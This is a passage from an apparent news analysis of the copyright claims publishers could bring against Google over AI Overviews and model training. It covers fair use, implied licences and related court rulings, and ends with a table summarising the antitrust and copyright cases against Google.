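Penske and the local newspapers brought competition claims, so Mehta did not decide whether Google may legally copy their articles. In a copyright case, publishers would not have to prove a monopoly, define a market or show an agreement, but they would face other problems.

To sue, the newspaper would have to own the copyright in the article and, in the United States, normally register it first. It would then have to show that Google copied the article's expression, meaning the wording and the way the writer selected and arranged the material. Copyright doesn't cover the fact that a pool is closing, so if an AI Overview gives the closing date in different words, the newspaper has a weak claim, even if the answer satisfies every reader who would otherwise have clicked. The claim is stronger if the overview follows the article's sentences or reproduces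 its structure point by point.

In November 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed a group of publishers to pursue a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere copied so much from their articles that people could read them as substitutes. The judge did not decide whether the summaries were illegal, but the ruling means that changing some of the words does not automatically make a summary legal.

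The newspaper could also sue over copies that readers never see. Google copies the whole article when it crawls the page, and may copy it again when it trains a model or passes the text to one for grounding. These copies are easier to prove than an answer's similarity to the article, but Google has two main defences.

Google could argue that a publisher gives it permission by not using the Search Console opt-out. In 2006 a federal court in Nevada found that a writer had given Google an implied licence to show stored copies of his pages, because he knew about the tag that would have prevented it and didn't use it. The opt-out may therefore strengthen the legal position of publishers that use it and weaken that of publishers that don't use it because they want to keep their search traffic.

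Google may also have a written licence. The local newspapers told Mehta that Google requires publishers using tools such as Search Console to grant it a perpetual, royalty-free licence to content they submit. A court would have to decide whether "submitted" content includes pages that Googlebot collected by itself, which would be a generous reading of the word.

Google's other defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. American courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. The experiment that hid AI Overviews would be useful evidence of the market effect. But the newspaper would have to show that it lost readers because Google copied its expression, not because Google gave them bare facts, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

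Abu-Fadel notes that an appeals court recently upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a competing legal research product on Thomson Reuters' material. The ruling helps publishers argue that copying to build a competitor is not fair use. The case is only partly comparable to their dispute with Google, because Ross never sent Thomson Reuters any readers, while Google can point to the clicks it sends publishers.

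Google is also defending a copyright suit in California over the training of its AI models. In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed claims about ten models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Gemini was not among the ten, and Lee let some infringement claims go ahead. Publishers would also have difficulty linking a particular article to a particular model, since they can't inspect Google's training data.

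Even a publisher that won a copyright case might still depend on Google. A court could award damages or forbid the copying, but copyright law doesn't require Google to list anyone's site. Google could then make a free licence a condition of appearing in search, and after Mehta's rulings publishers would have trouble challenging that under US antitrust law. However, an express licence would be the kind of agreement that Mehta could not find in Penske's case.

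### The cases side by side

| Case | Legal theory | Remedy sought or available | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government v. Google (search) | Illegal maintenance of a search monopoly | An AI opt-out for publishers, among many other measures | Opt-out refused 2 September 2025; both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 |
| Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich v. Google | Tying, monopolisation and unlawful acquisitions | Damages and court orders | Dismissed March 2026 |
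| Penske Media v. Google | Reciprocal dealing, tying and monopolisation | Damages and an order to end the practice | Dismissed 30 September 2026, with a right to appeal |
| Chegg v. Google | Much the same as Penske's | Damages and an order to end the practice | Dismissed 30 September 2026, with a right to appeal |
| European Commission investigation | Abuse of a dominant position | Commitments, an order to change the terms, or a fine | Open; publishers' answers on the opt-out due 28 August 2026 |
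| French competition authority | Breach of earlier commitments to news publishers | Fine | €250 million fine, March 2024 |
| California suit over Google's AI training | Copyright infringement | Damages and court orders | Some claims dismissed and others allowed to proceed, September 2025 |
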